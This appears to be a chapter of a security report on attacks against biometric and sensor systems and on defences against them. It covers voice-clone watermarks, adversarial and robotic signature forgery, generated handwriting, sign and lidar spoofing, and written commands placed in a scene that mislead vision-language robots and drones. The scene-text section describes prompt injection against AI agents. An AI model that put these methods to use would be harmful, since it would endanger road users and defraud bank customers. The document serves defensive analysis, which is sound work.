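Call-centre staff should not have to judge the answers by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people identified 71.2% of fakes correctly but only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar test in 2021. People had apparently become more suspicious of all recordings. A detector got 94.5% right. In the *PITCH* experiments, people judging a difficult selection of recordings were 72.6% accurate alone and 79.4% accurate with a program's advice, while the program alone reached 87.7%. The advice corrected many mistakes,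 but when it was wrong it also led people to change correct judgements.

A spoken challenge is therefore best kept for calls that already look suspicious. It gives the detector better audio to analyse and makes the fraudster work a little harder, but whispering convincingly on request does not prove a caller's identity.

### Watermarks in generated speech

Companies that offer voice cloning can mark their output with an audio *watermark*, a pattern that listeners can't hear but a matching detector can find, even after someone edits the recording. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) notes that laws, above all the EU's AI Act, increasingly require such disclosure.

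Current watermarks mostly survive MP3 compression, added noise and similar processing. Neural codecs are a greater threat because they rebuild the sound from a short code that may omit the watermark. A watermark that survives ordinary editing may therefore not survive this reconstruction (*NeuMark*, 2026). An attacker can use such a codec to remove a watermark without knowing how it works, and a transmission system that uses one might remove it by accident.

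Newer watermarks survive neural codecs better. *DuraMark* (2026) hides its pattern in the duration of speech sounds, which a codec must preserve for the speech to sound right. It detected over 95% of marked recordings after neural codecs had rebuilt them, whereas one older method failed against most such processing and two others worked only in some cases. Listeners rated its speech 4.04 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.35 for real recordings. Other researchers train the watermark together with neural codecs or place it in the codec's internal representation of the audio. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) found that such methods have to trade sound quality against the watermark's survival.

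Even a stronger watermark works only if the cloning system adds it. All three systems in the study by Hong and colleagues were free to download, and a fraudster who runs one can choose a version without a watermark or remove the code that inserts it. A bank should therefore not treat a missing watermark as evidence that a caller is genuine.

Finding a watermark is more informative, because it shows that a machine produced at least part of the speech, provided the detector rarely raises false alarms. The bank could then stop relying on the voice and ask for another form of identification. It should not treat the caller as a criminal straight away, since some people who have lost their voice to illness speak through a synthetic copy of it.

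## Verifying signatures and handwriting

Software that verifies a signature on a posted form has to decide whether the account holder signed it, usually from only a scan of a few centimetres of ink. A bank can ask a suspicious caller to say another sentence, but the person who signed the form is no longer there to sign again.

### Pictures of ink and records of movement

*Offline* verification uses only an image of the finished signature. *Online* verification uses a tablet or an electronic pen to record the movement as the person signs. According to *The Research on the Handwriting Stability in Different Devices and Conditions*, the standard format for these recordings stores the pen tip's position, its pressure and the time in separate channels. Software can use this data to calculate the speed, rhythm and order of the strokes, but a forger who has seen only the finished signature has to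 guess all three.

A scan preserves at best faint traces of how the pen moved. Bird (2022) points out in *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-Independent Signature Verification* that people write their own signatures quickly, while forgers tend to write slowly. The darkness of the ink gives a rough indication of speed and pressure. Offline verification, which uses scans, is still the more common kind because so many people sign on paper.

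Many current verifiers turn a signature into an embedding, as face matchers do. Some then compare two embeddings, while others train a small classifier for each customer to separate that person's signatures from everyone else's.

### Random, simple and skilled forgeries

A *random forgery* is another person's genuine signature, submitted under the victim's name with no attempt at imitation. In a *simple forgery*, the forger knows the victim's name but has never seen the signature, and writes the name in an invented style. In a *skilled forgery*, the forger has a sample of the signature and has practised copying it. *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)* (Amjad, Goeller and colleagues, 2024) instead labels forgeries as blind, traced or skilled.

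A verifier can reject nearly all random forgeries because the names differ, but still accept many skilled ones. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of forgery a vendor's error rate refers to.

### Setting a threshold from five signatures

Nobody signs exactly the same way twice. A signature changes when the signer stands at a counter, writes in a cramped box or has a sore wrist, and some people's signatures vary much more than others'. A bank typically has only a handful of samples from which to learn how much variation is normal for a customer.

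Suppose the bank scores five of Ana's signatures against a reference and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If her sixth signature varies in the same way as the others, each of the six is equally likely to score lowest, so the bank has a 1 in 6 chance, or about 17%, of rejecting the sixth. It would need 99 signatures to bring that down to 1%. A lower threshold would reject fewer of Ana's genuine signatures, but without forgeries of her signature, the bank can't estimate how many more forgeries would pass.

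In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) trained a classifier for each person on five genuine signatures. The table shows the equal error rate (EER) against skilled forgeries on four public collections.

| Collection | People | One threshold for everyone | A threshold for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
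| MCYT-75 | 75 | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| CEDAR | 55 | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| GPDS-160 | 160 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Brazilian PUC-PR | 60 | 5.2% | 2.7% |

Individual thresholds reduced the errors in every case, and by more than half on CEDAR. But finding the threshold at which the two error rates are equal requires forgeries as well as genuine signatures, and a bank won't have skilled forgeries of each customer's signature. The last column is therefore a best case, and its error rates are still far above the false match rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires for biometric logins.

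### When an attacker can alter the image

An adversarial change to a signature is useful only if the attacker can get it into the image that the verifier reads. Hafemann and colleagues worked through a general taxonomy of attacks on biometric systems to find where this is possible:

- A customer who pays in a cheque by photographing it with an app can alter the picture first. This is an injection attack.
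- A forger can print a pattern over a signature on paper. Printing can only darken the paper, and the pattern has to survive the scanner. In early experiments, the restriction to darkening alone raised the amount of noise needed by about 50%.
- An insider can alter the stored reference images so that they still look like Ana's to a clerk but match someone else's signature. If the system updates its references automatically, an outsider may be able to add altered ones gradually.

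If a clerk scans an ordinary paper form at the counter, the attacker has only the printed pattern to work with.

The attacker may want the verifier to accept a forgery or to reject a genuine signature, for example so that a bank refuses to pay a cheque the attacker signed. Hafemann and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on undefended verifiers, using digital images. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each case.

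| What the attacker has | Genuine signature rejected | Skilled forgery accepted | Random forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete verifier | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| The neural network, but not the signatures used to train the classifiers | 98% | 83% | 75% |
| Only a similar network trained on other people | 64% | 2.3% | 0% |

Getting a forgery accepted was much harder than getting a genuine signature rejected, probably because a signature must match in many places to be accepted, and a disturbance in any of them can cause a rejection. It also took more noise than attacks on ordinary photographs, and the noise was often visible on a mostly blank page. A bank that keeps its network secret gains far more protection against accepting forgeries than against rejecting genuine signatures.

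After adversarial training, an attacker who had the complete verifier needed more noise but still succeeded at least 97% of the time. An attacker who had only a similar network got up to 8% of skilled forgeries accepted, compared with 2.3% before the training. Erasing faint marks from the background cut the success rate of the strongest attack on skilled forgeries from 100% to between 12% and 14%. On the adversarially trained network, it cut the rate only to between 77% and 84%, presumably because the stronger noise survived the cleaning. The attacker did not know about the cleaning in any of these tests, so an attack designed to get around it would probably do better.

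### Later white-box and black-box attacks

In *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked a verifier that compares the embeddings of two signatures. They treated a forgery and the genuine signature as the same text in two slightly different styles, and made small changes to the forgery's image to bring it closer to the genuine style.

The verifier accepted 99.7% of the altered forgeries on the CEDAR collection and 82.9% on a collection of Bengali signatures. After adversarial training, it still accepted 93.7% and 51.8% respectively. The attacker needs both the model and a clear sample of the genuine signature, which a dishonest employee could have but many ordinary thieves would not.

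Guo and colleagues also tried six standard attacks, and none in its ordinary form got a forgery accepted. This is weak evidence that the verifier resists them. Some of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 77 brightness steps out of 255, and a white-box attack that always fails when allowed such large changes has probably been poorly adapted to its target. Hafemann and colleagues found that a standard attack succeeded nearly every time, although against a different verifier.

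Bird cites two black-box attacks with high success rates. The first, a 2021 attack by Li and colleagues, changes only certain regions of the signature and succeeded in 92.1% of cases. Causing a rejection may also count as a success, so that figure doesn't show how often a forgery passed. The second, a "hill-climbing" attack, improves a fake step by step using the verifier's responses, and it beat one system 95% of the time. A bank can make this kind of attack harder by withholding the verifier's scores, as with face matchers.

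### Signatures from generative models

Many signature generators are *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). One network produces fake signatures, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A *variational autoencoder* compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from that code, so that new codes yield new images. *AuthSig* (2025), a method for protecting scanned signatures from reuse, combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model. It first retrains the autoencoder on signatures to preserve fine strokes.

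Amjad and colleagues designed a GAN to deceive signature verifiers. They argue that a forgery must not be too close to the original, since a perfect copy lacks natural variation. The generator in their preferred version learns mainly from human forgeries because, they reason, forgers concentrate on the features that matter most. Across three collections, four research verifiers accepted 91% to 100% of its signatures, but only 18% to 34% of those from a diffusion model in the same tests.

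The size of the experiment is unclear. Amjad and colleagues describe generating ten forgeries with each model, but several of their success rates, such as 96.25%, are impossible with ten images. That rate would fit 77 successes in 80 trials. They also trained the verifiers themselves, on the same collections as the generator, so the results may not hold for a bank's verifier.

Bird's test of a GAN was larger but easier to pass. A verifier accepted 297 of 1,000 generated images, although the GAN was not imitating any particular person and many of its images were what Bird calls "generalised clouds of pixels". The verifier apparently did not compare the images with a customer's reference signature. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the verifier was badly designed than that a GAN can forge Ana's signature. After Bird trained the verifier further on generated images labelled as forgeries,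 it accepted 50 of 1,000.

### Robots that write with a pen

A robot can write in ink on paper, so a forger who uses one doesn't need access to the image file. Shaw, Warmbier and Zippo (2018), of the New York police laboratory, described advances in robotic handwriting as a new challenge for document examiners, who had previously dealt with devices such as the autopen.

Bird tested two inexpensive robots against the same verifier. Software traced the centre line of a scanned signature and converted it into pen movements, which the robot used to write the signature on paper. Bird then scanned the paper and submitted the scan to the verifier. Each robot made 25 forgeries for the attack and another 25 for retraining the verifier.

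| Robot | Accepted before retraining | Accepted after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Line-us | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| iDraw 2.0 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

On the evidence scale used earlier, this moves forged signatures from a digital result to a physical laboratory result. But with only 25 attempts, an observed rate of 32% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 54%, and an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%.

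The verifier was also weak before retraining. It classified 87% of human signatures correctly, and Bird's other figures imply that it accepted between 11% and 15% of handmade forgeries. The Line-us robot may therefore have done no better than a human forger. Retraining probably helped against these two robots, but Bird does not report how many genuine signatures the retrained verifier rejected, so it may just have rejected more signatures of every kind.

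Robots of this kind copy one existing signature, so the forgery may match a signature on an old cheque or letter almost stroke for stroke. If a bank has that document, it should treat a near-perfect match as suspicious.

### What trained examination established

Forensic document examiners look at features such as line quality, proportions, pen lifts and signs of hesitation. Marcinowski-Prażmowski trained a GAN to forge signatures from limited examples, then examined the forgeries to test whether these traditional methods still work on them (*Generative-adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures*, *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, 2025).

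The examination found features that could justify rejecting the forgeries. Most of these came from the poor visual quality of the images, which better generators could correct. The study therefore supports using an examiner against crude fakes, but it does not establish that traditional methods would expose sharp ones. It also did not measure how often examiners reach the right answer.

Marcinowski-Prażmowski also warns that examiners often work from digital copies, where traditional methods may miss a generated signature unless someone also examines the file. Amjad and colleagues claim much higher success for their forgeries, but they tested them against software. Neither study tested the same forgeries on both software and an examiner, so they can't show which is harder to fool.

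In June 2025 OSAC, a US body that develops standards for forensic science, approved a statement of research needs titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations* (2025). OSAC gave high priority to finding out whether examiners can distinguish AI-generated handwriting from natural writing, and said no research had yet filled this gap. It overlooked the Polish study, but that study covered only signatures from one generator.

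### Imitating handwriting from a single word

A forger may want a whole letter of authorisation in a victim's handwriting, not only a signature. *Spatio-Temporal Handwriting Imitation* (2020) needed just one handwritten line to produce new text in a person's style. In *GANwriting* (2020), 200 people tried to tell real words from generated ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged only whether a person had written each word, and passing that test is easier than imitating a particular person's handwriting.

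*InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely generated handwriting resembled a particular person's. The researchers gave generators a sample of the person's handwriting, a single word in the main test, and used two independent models to rank the possible writers of the generated words. The models ranked the intended person first 11.9% of the time and in the top five 36.5% of the time. The imitations captured part of the person's style, but the models usually ranked someone else higher. A recipient who has never compared the handwriting closely may be much easier to fool.

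*InkShield* is designed to protect handwriting samples before people publish them. It makes small adversarial changes along the edges of the strokes, where they are hard to see, to push imitations away from the writer's style. The rates fell to 2.0% and 8.8%. This could help someone who posts handwritten notes online, but it can't protect a letter or form that a forger already has.

Generators can also imitate pen movement. *DiffInk* (2025) produces pen paths in a person's style from a recording of them writing fewer than ten characters. Such a recording is harder for an attacker to obtain than a picture of the person's handwriting, but a bank still should not assume that only a person could have produced a plausible recording.

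### Detecting generated handwriting

*MSF-DiffDet* (Liang, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of diffusion models in the strokes and in the image's frequencies, meaning how sharply its brightness changes from place to place. The researchers trained it on fakes from one generator, fixed the threshold and then tested it under different conditions.

| Test material | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Genuine writing flagged |
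|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator as in training | 93.5% | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
| New generator, same collection of handwriting | 89.2% | 7.8% | 13.9% |
| New generator, collection and script (Chinese) | 64.9% | 40.5% | 29.7% |

At the second row's rate, a bank that receives 10,000 genuine handwritten forms a day would have about 1,390 false alarms.

A detector that works on one new generator may fail on another. When Liang and colleagues trained on the second generator and tested on the first, every detector they compared caught only 6% to 9% of the fakes at the preset threshold. Their own detector still ranked fakes above genuine writing fairly well, so a new threshold might have let it catch more, but choosing one requires examples of the new fakes.

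Detectors can also learn to rely on features of the scan instead of the handwriting. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier detector, about 90% accurate, that relied mainly on paper texture and bleeding ink in the genuine scans. They tested their own detector for this by erasing the strokes from 100 fakes it had caught. It still gave the nearly blank images an average forgery probability of 81%. Without the same test on genuine pages, it is impossible to tell whether the detector recognises fakes by their backgrounds or calls any blank image a forgery.

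Blur also reduced the detector's accuracy, to 63.7% when moderate and 52.1% when severe, which is close to guessing. Accuracy was 89.5% when software imitated printing and scanning, but the researchers did not test real printers, scanners or phone cameras. The detector's accuracy on a generated letter that a forger prints and posts to a bank is therefore unknown.

### Misreading an amount

Some systems read handwriting without checking who wrote it, for example to find the amount on a cheque. These systems label characters, so an attacker could try to make them misread a digit, much as stickers can change the label a system gives a road sign. The success rates for signatures do not apply to this task. A bank can compare the amount in figures with the amount in words and send the cheque to a clerk if they differ, so an attacker would have to make the system misread both as the same wrong amount.

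### Choosing defences with little field evidence

There is much less evidence about deployed systems for signatures and handwriting than for faces and voices. Hafemann, Guo, Amjad, Bird and their colleagues all attacked verifiers they had trained themselves, and there is no signature test comparable to NIST's work on faces or the ASVspoof contests. Bird cites UK cheque fraud losses of £53.6 million in 2019 and £12.3 million in 2020, but these totals don't show whether software accepted any forged signatures. A bank should therefore rely on automatic verification only for low-value decisions, and choose defences that don't depend on it.

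Recording pen movement is worthwhile when customers sign in a branch, where the bank controls the tablet. The tablet should cryptographically sign the pen data before sending it, or an attacker could inject a generated pen path. This protection is weaker on a customer's own device, for the same reasons as with a selfie.

For a valuable paper document, the bank should demand the original. Li and Liu (2021), in *An examination of handwritten signatures forged using photosensitive signature stamp*, used microscopes, infrared light, fluorescence and measurements of the ink's colour spectrum to study stamps that reproduce a person's signature. An ordinary scan loses most of this evidence, as well as the marks of pen pressure on the paper. With the original, an examiner can also detect a signature copied from another document and printed.

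A verifier's training data should include generated and robotic forgeries, labelled as fakes. *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (2026) found that adding generated words to real samples improved the identification of writers, including when real samples were scarce. It treated the generated words as examples of the real person's writing. A bank that did the same with signatures could train its verifier to accept forgeries. The bank should also keep forgeries from one generator and one robot out of the training data for testing, and check that the retrained verifier doesn't reject more genuine customers.

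Where the law allows, a cryptographic signature avoids most of these problems. The customer's software signs the document with her secret key, and any later change to the document makes the check fail, as with a picture signed at the camera. Anyone can paste a picture of Ana's signature onto another document, but a cryptographic signature is valid only for the document she signed. The bank still has to verify her identity before it trusts the key, and she has to keep the key safe.

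The US ESIGN Act of 2000, quoted in *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, bars denying a signature legal effect just because it is electronic. That protection can extend to a scanned image as well as a cryptographic signature, so a signature's legal validity is no evidence that it is hard to forge. Some documents, such as wills in many countries, must still be signed in ink, and anyone relying on one should keep the original.

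## Protecting the sensors that guide machines

Cars, drones and robots rely on cameras, microphones and *lidar*, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker who deceives these sensors can succeed without imitating anyone, by making the machine brake, steer, land or pick something up when it shouldn't, or fail to when it should. A car has to react to a road sign within seconds, so it can't delay its decision the way a bank can hold a suspicious cheque for a day.

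### Hiding an object or creating a false one

A *hiding attack* stops a machine from detecting something real. An *appearing attack* makes it detect something that isn't there. The two cause different accidents:

| Attack | Example | Likely hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | A stop sign | The car enters a junction without stopping |
| Hiding | A pedestrian or parked car | Collision |
| Appearing | A 5 km/h limit on a motorway | Sudden braking, and a collision from behind |
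| Appearing | A wall in the lidar data | The car stops and blocks the road |

A false reading does not always cause an accident. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and stressed that an error has to survive several later steps. The vehicle combines readings from its sensors, tracks objects over time, predicts their movement and plans a response, and each step can remove the error or make it worse. In many cars, a recognised road sign only appears on the dashboard, so the hazard also depends on how much the driver relies on that display.

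### Road signs and four commercial cars

The stickers in the experiment NIST described misled a research model that classifies signs. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars to test whether such attacks also work on cars that people can buy. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested from this list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

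One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers recreated three published hiding attacks and prepared each on two substitute models, making 30 combinations of attack, model and pair. They printed the patterns, stuck them on real signs and drove past each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

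| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, according to its own paper | Success on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the rest never worked. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and neither attack could hide a speed limit sign from that car. FTE's paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but the attack failed on all four cars in these tests.

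The two columns measure slightly different things, because the original papers mostly counted video frames and Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whole drives. They made only three drives per combination, so an attack that failed in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, they counted every car sold by all five possible brands, including one they didn't test, so they assumed that one model represents a whole brand.

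### Why one detection can be enough

The researchers suspected that the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there, and dropped it from memory only after passing the spot. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

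If a car remembers every sign it detects, attackers will find it harder to hide a real sign but easier to make the car detect a false one. Suppose the car takes 20 independent pictures of a sign as it approaches. A sticker that hides the sign in 90% of pictures has to work in all 20, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false sign that fools the car in only 10% of pictures has to work just once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

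Wang, Xie and colleagues use a similar model, but they count stretches of road instead of pictures. In simplified notation:

hiding succeeds with probability *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₘ

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₘ)

Here *h* and *a* are the success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks on each stretch, and *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*) is the number of stretches. The car first detects signs at distance *d*, drives at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign. The paper's estimate for normal speeds is two to five stretches, far fewer than 20. If each attack works half the time on each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and making a false sign appear succeeds 97% of the time.

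The formula also suggests that the cars might miss more signs at normal speeds than they did in the road test. For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so over that distance at 5 mph, but only about four at 30 mph. A sticker that blocks each chance 90% of the time would succeed on 9% of drives at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

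Both the 20-picture example and the paper's model multiply probabilities, which is correct only if successes are independent. They usually aren't, because the sticker and the light hardly change from one picture to the next. If every picture in a drive gave the same result, the 90% sticker would hide the sign on 90% of drives and the 10% false sign would appear on 10%. Real rates should lie between these figures and the calculated ones. Every combination in the road test either always worked or never did, which suggests that success depended more on the car and the pattern than on luck in each picture.

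Allowing for memory can change which attack appears more effective. In tests on a known research model, SIB's hiding sticker worked in about three times as many frames as its false sign did. At ordinary speeds, however, the formulas that allow for memory give the hiding sticker a 45.1% chance of success and the false sign 87.6%. On six unfamiliar models, the chances are 12.4% and 64.2%.

### False signs disguised as pictures

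Later tests on cars support the prediction that false signs are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or graffiti. Sign-recognition systems mistake these pictures for traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

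The researchers drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each set-up. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of drives. The test was in sunny weather and recorded only what appeared on the screen, so it doesn't show that either car would have braked. In a separate simulation, a false stop sign made a self-driving car stop in all ten runs. Three earlier patterns never made it stop, mainly because the car recognised them too late to react.

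The disguise was only partly convincing. Of 121 people shown the pictures, 21% saw a real sign, but only 41% thought such pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

### Patches that hide people from cameras

A printed patch can also hide a person from detection software. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed someone from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The software reliably detected the person holding a blank sheet of paper but missed the same person holding a patch, so covering part of the body was not enough to prevent detection. The test used a phone camera and research models, and did not involve a car's own braking system.

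An attacker may not need to know which detector a car uses. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue, 2026) describes patches designed using several detectors at once, and reports that they worked better than earlier patches against detectors not used in the design, both digitally and in the real world.

### False and missing lidar readings

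An attacker can corrupt a lidar's readings by aiming another laser at it. The extra pulses can create false points or mask the reflections from a real object.

Until recently, researchers had done this only at short range and walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tracked a car from 110 metres away as it approached at up to 60 km/h. They tried to stop two recent lidars from detecting a pedestrian standing beside the lane. One lidar had *pulse fingerprinting*, which varies the gap between paired pulses and ignores reflections that don't match. The table shows the results at 60 km/h.

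| Distance to the pedestrian | Ordinary lidar: hidden by the attack | Detected without attack | Fingerprinting lidar: hidden by the attack | Detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake, plus 17 metres for each second it takes to react. A car that relied on the ordinary lidar alone would therefore have detected the pedestrian too late. The evidence for the fingerprinting lidar is weaker because its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack, so the laser may have made no difference at that range.

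In these fast tests, a person drove the car, and the lidar data did not control it. Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving program, but only at low speed. At 5 km/h, the vehicle crashed into an inflatable car that it had stopped for without the attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. Nobody has yet combined the two tests, but their results together make a serious accident at higher speed plausible for a vehicle that depends on lidar.

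False objects are harder to create on newer lidars, many of which fire at slightly random times. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to place a false object within five metres of a car with modern sensors. They describe a more practical attack, in which a false vehicle appears farther away and seems to move. The car predicts that this vehicle will enter its path and brakes hard. Lasers aren't always necessary. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, creating false obstacles or concealing real ones.

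A vehicle can also use lidar to find its position by comparing its surroundings with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three common positioning programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where many distinct features had made it difficult. The paper's defence compares the lidar's estimate with one from *inertial sensors*, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and turning. A laser pointed at the lidar does not affect these sensors, and the comparison detected the attacks and reduced the error. But inertial estimates drift, so they can replace lidar only for a short time.

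### Robots that read what is written around them

Some newer robots and experimental cars use a *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Such a model can mistake writing in the scene for an instruction.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed written commands in the view of several of these systems. The best attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving model and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to land. These were simulations, but signs also misled a real robot vehicle at least 87% of the time. A sign's colours could matter as well as its wording. When a sign said "Proceed" at a crossing with pedestrians, the driving model correctly stopped, but it drove on after the researchers changed the sign's colours.

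Memory can also prolong these errors. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) simulated a household robot that had to fetch an object, with stickers bearing the object's name placed elsewhere in the room. The robot stored the false label in its map of the home and kept using it after the sticker was out of view, sometimes delivering the wrong object. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials. The researchers replaced part of the original robot's software because its object detector couldn't read text, so the result applies to robots that identify objects with a vision-language model.

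Existing fixes reduce this weakness without removing it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) warns that a fix for one model may fail on another. Much of the evidence also comes from simulation. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several attacks tested on real robots and others tested only in simulation. A designer can limit the damage by not letting written text control safety decisions. A separate collision check should be able to stop the vehicle whatever the language model outputs.

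### Commands that people cannot hear

Microphones can pick up commands that nobody nearby hears. Strong ultrasound is too high-pitched for people to hear, but a microphone's electronics can distort it into a signal at audible frequencies. A beam of light that varies in brightness like a sound wave can also produce a signal in the tiny microphones of phones and smart speakers. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on voice assistants.

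Manufacturers can filter out ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier and shield the microphone from direct light. A device with several microphones can also compare their signals to detect an attack, because a narrow beam usually hits only one. If the comparison is too strict, the device will reject real commands when a hand covers one microphone. Recognising the owner's voice is weak protection, since the hidden command can use a cloned voice. A device that unlocks a door or starts a car should also require a button press or a code.

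### From experiments to real roads

On the evidence scale used earlier, attacks using altered road signs now count as tested on a commercial product. Lidar spoofing reaches the same grade for mass-produced sensors, but not for a complete commercial vehicle. All these results come from researchers, and none confirms that anyone has used such an attack to cause harm.

A real attack could easily go unnoticed. After a crash, investigators would need the recorded sensor data to tell a laser attack from an ordinary fault, and the attacker could have taken the laser away.

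### Agreement between sensors

A car with a camera and a lidar can compare their readings before it brakes. How well this works depends on the rule for combining them.

| Rule | Attack hides an object from one sensor | Attack creates a false object in one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | The car brakes correctly | The car brakes for nothing |
| Brake only if both report it | The car fails to brake | The car correctly drives on |

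Suppose a vehicle has two sensors, and each independently misses 1% of obstacles. If the vehicle reacts when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of them but responds to the false alarms of both sensors. If it reacts only when both sensors report an obstacle, it has very few false alarms but misses about 2% of obstacles. Designers can combine these rules, for instance by making the vehicle slow gently when one sensor reports something and brake hard when both do.

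Sato and colleagues think combining sensors helps but is far from sufficient, because many self-driving vehicles rely so heavily on lidar that the other sensors may not correct its errors. An attacker might also target the lidar and another sensor together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes creating the same false object in a camera and a lidar. This is not impossible, but it is much harder than deceiving one sensor, because the two signals would have to match in position and arrive almost together while the car moves and sunlight weakens the projection.

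Checking sensors against each other also helps less with signs than with obstacles, because a lidar can detect a flat board beside the road but can't reliably read the number printed on it.

### Consistency over time and with a map

If a car must detect a sign several times before acting on it, it brakes less often for false signs but misses more real ones. In the earlier example with 20 independent pictures, requiring three detections instead of one lowers the false sign's chance of success from 88% to 32% but raises the hiding sticker's chance from 12% to 68%.

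The number of detections a car should require before accepting a sign depends on the sign and where it is. A car could accept a stop sign at a junction after one detection, because missing it is dangerous, but require much more evidence for a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. Requiring repeated detections also does little against a picture that the car misreads in nearly every frame, as happened with some of the pictures made by Ma and colleagues.

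A map can provide context for checking whether a road sign is genuine. If the map gives a limit of 120 km/h and shows no junction, a stop sign detected there is suspect. But roadworks and accidents bring temporary signs that no map contains, so a car that always put the map first would ignore some of the most important signs. An outdated map could also make the car slow down for a limit that no longer applies. The map is useful only if the car's position is correct, and an attack on the positioning system can make the car use map data for the wrong stretch of road.

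The tests on the car park roof don't show how much maps help, because no map would have included the test signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources when reading signs.

### Covering up a patch

Some defences try to find and remove suspicious patches in a picture. Ma and colleagues tested three of these on their false signs. The one that blocked the most attacks still let 44% through, and with it the sign reader detected only 4% of real signs. The one that least affected real signs preserved detection of 97% of them but let 83% of attacks through.

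*Certified masking* can instead guarantee that no patch up to a chosen size will change the system's answer. The software covers part of the picture with a blank square, classifies what remains and repeats this with the square in different places. If the squares are large enough and close enough together, at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The software then adds a second square to check the answers. The guarantee holds for a sign if the classifier labels the unaltered sign correctly under every pair of squares.

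Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied this to 2,000 pictures of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of each picture. With ordinary classifiers, the guarantee held for only 1.7% to 4.8% of pictures, and for none of the speed-limit signs. A square over the centre hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

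The researchers then trained the classifiers on partly covered signs, and the share with a guarantee rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Under a real attack, their better classifier was 85.7% accurate, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary classifier without the defence. On unaltered signs, however, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 93.7%, which means about eight times as many mistakes. Some of those mistakes would be missed stops and others unnecessary braking.

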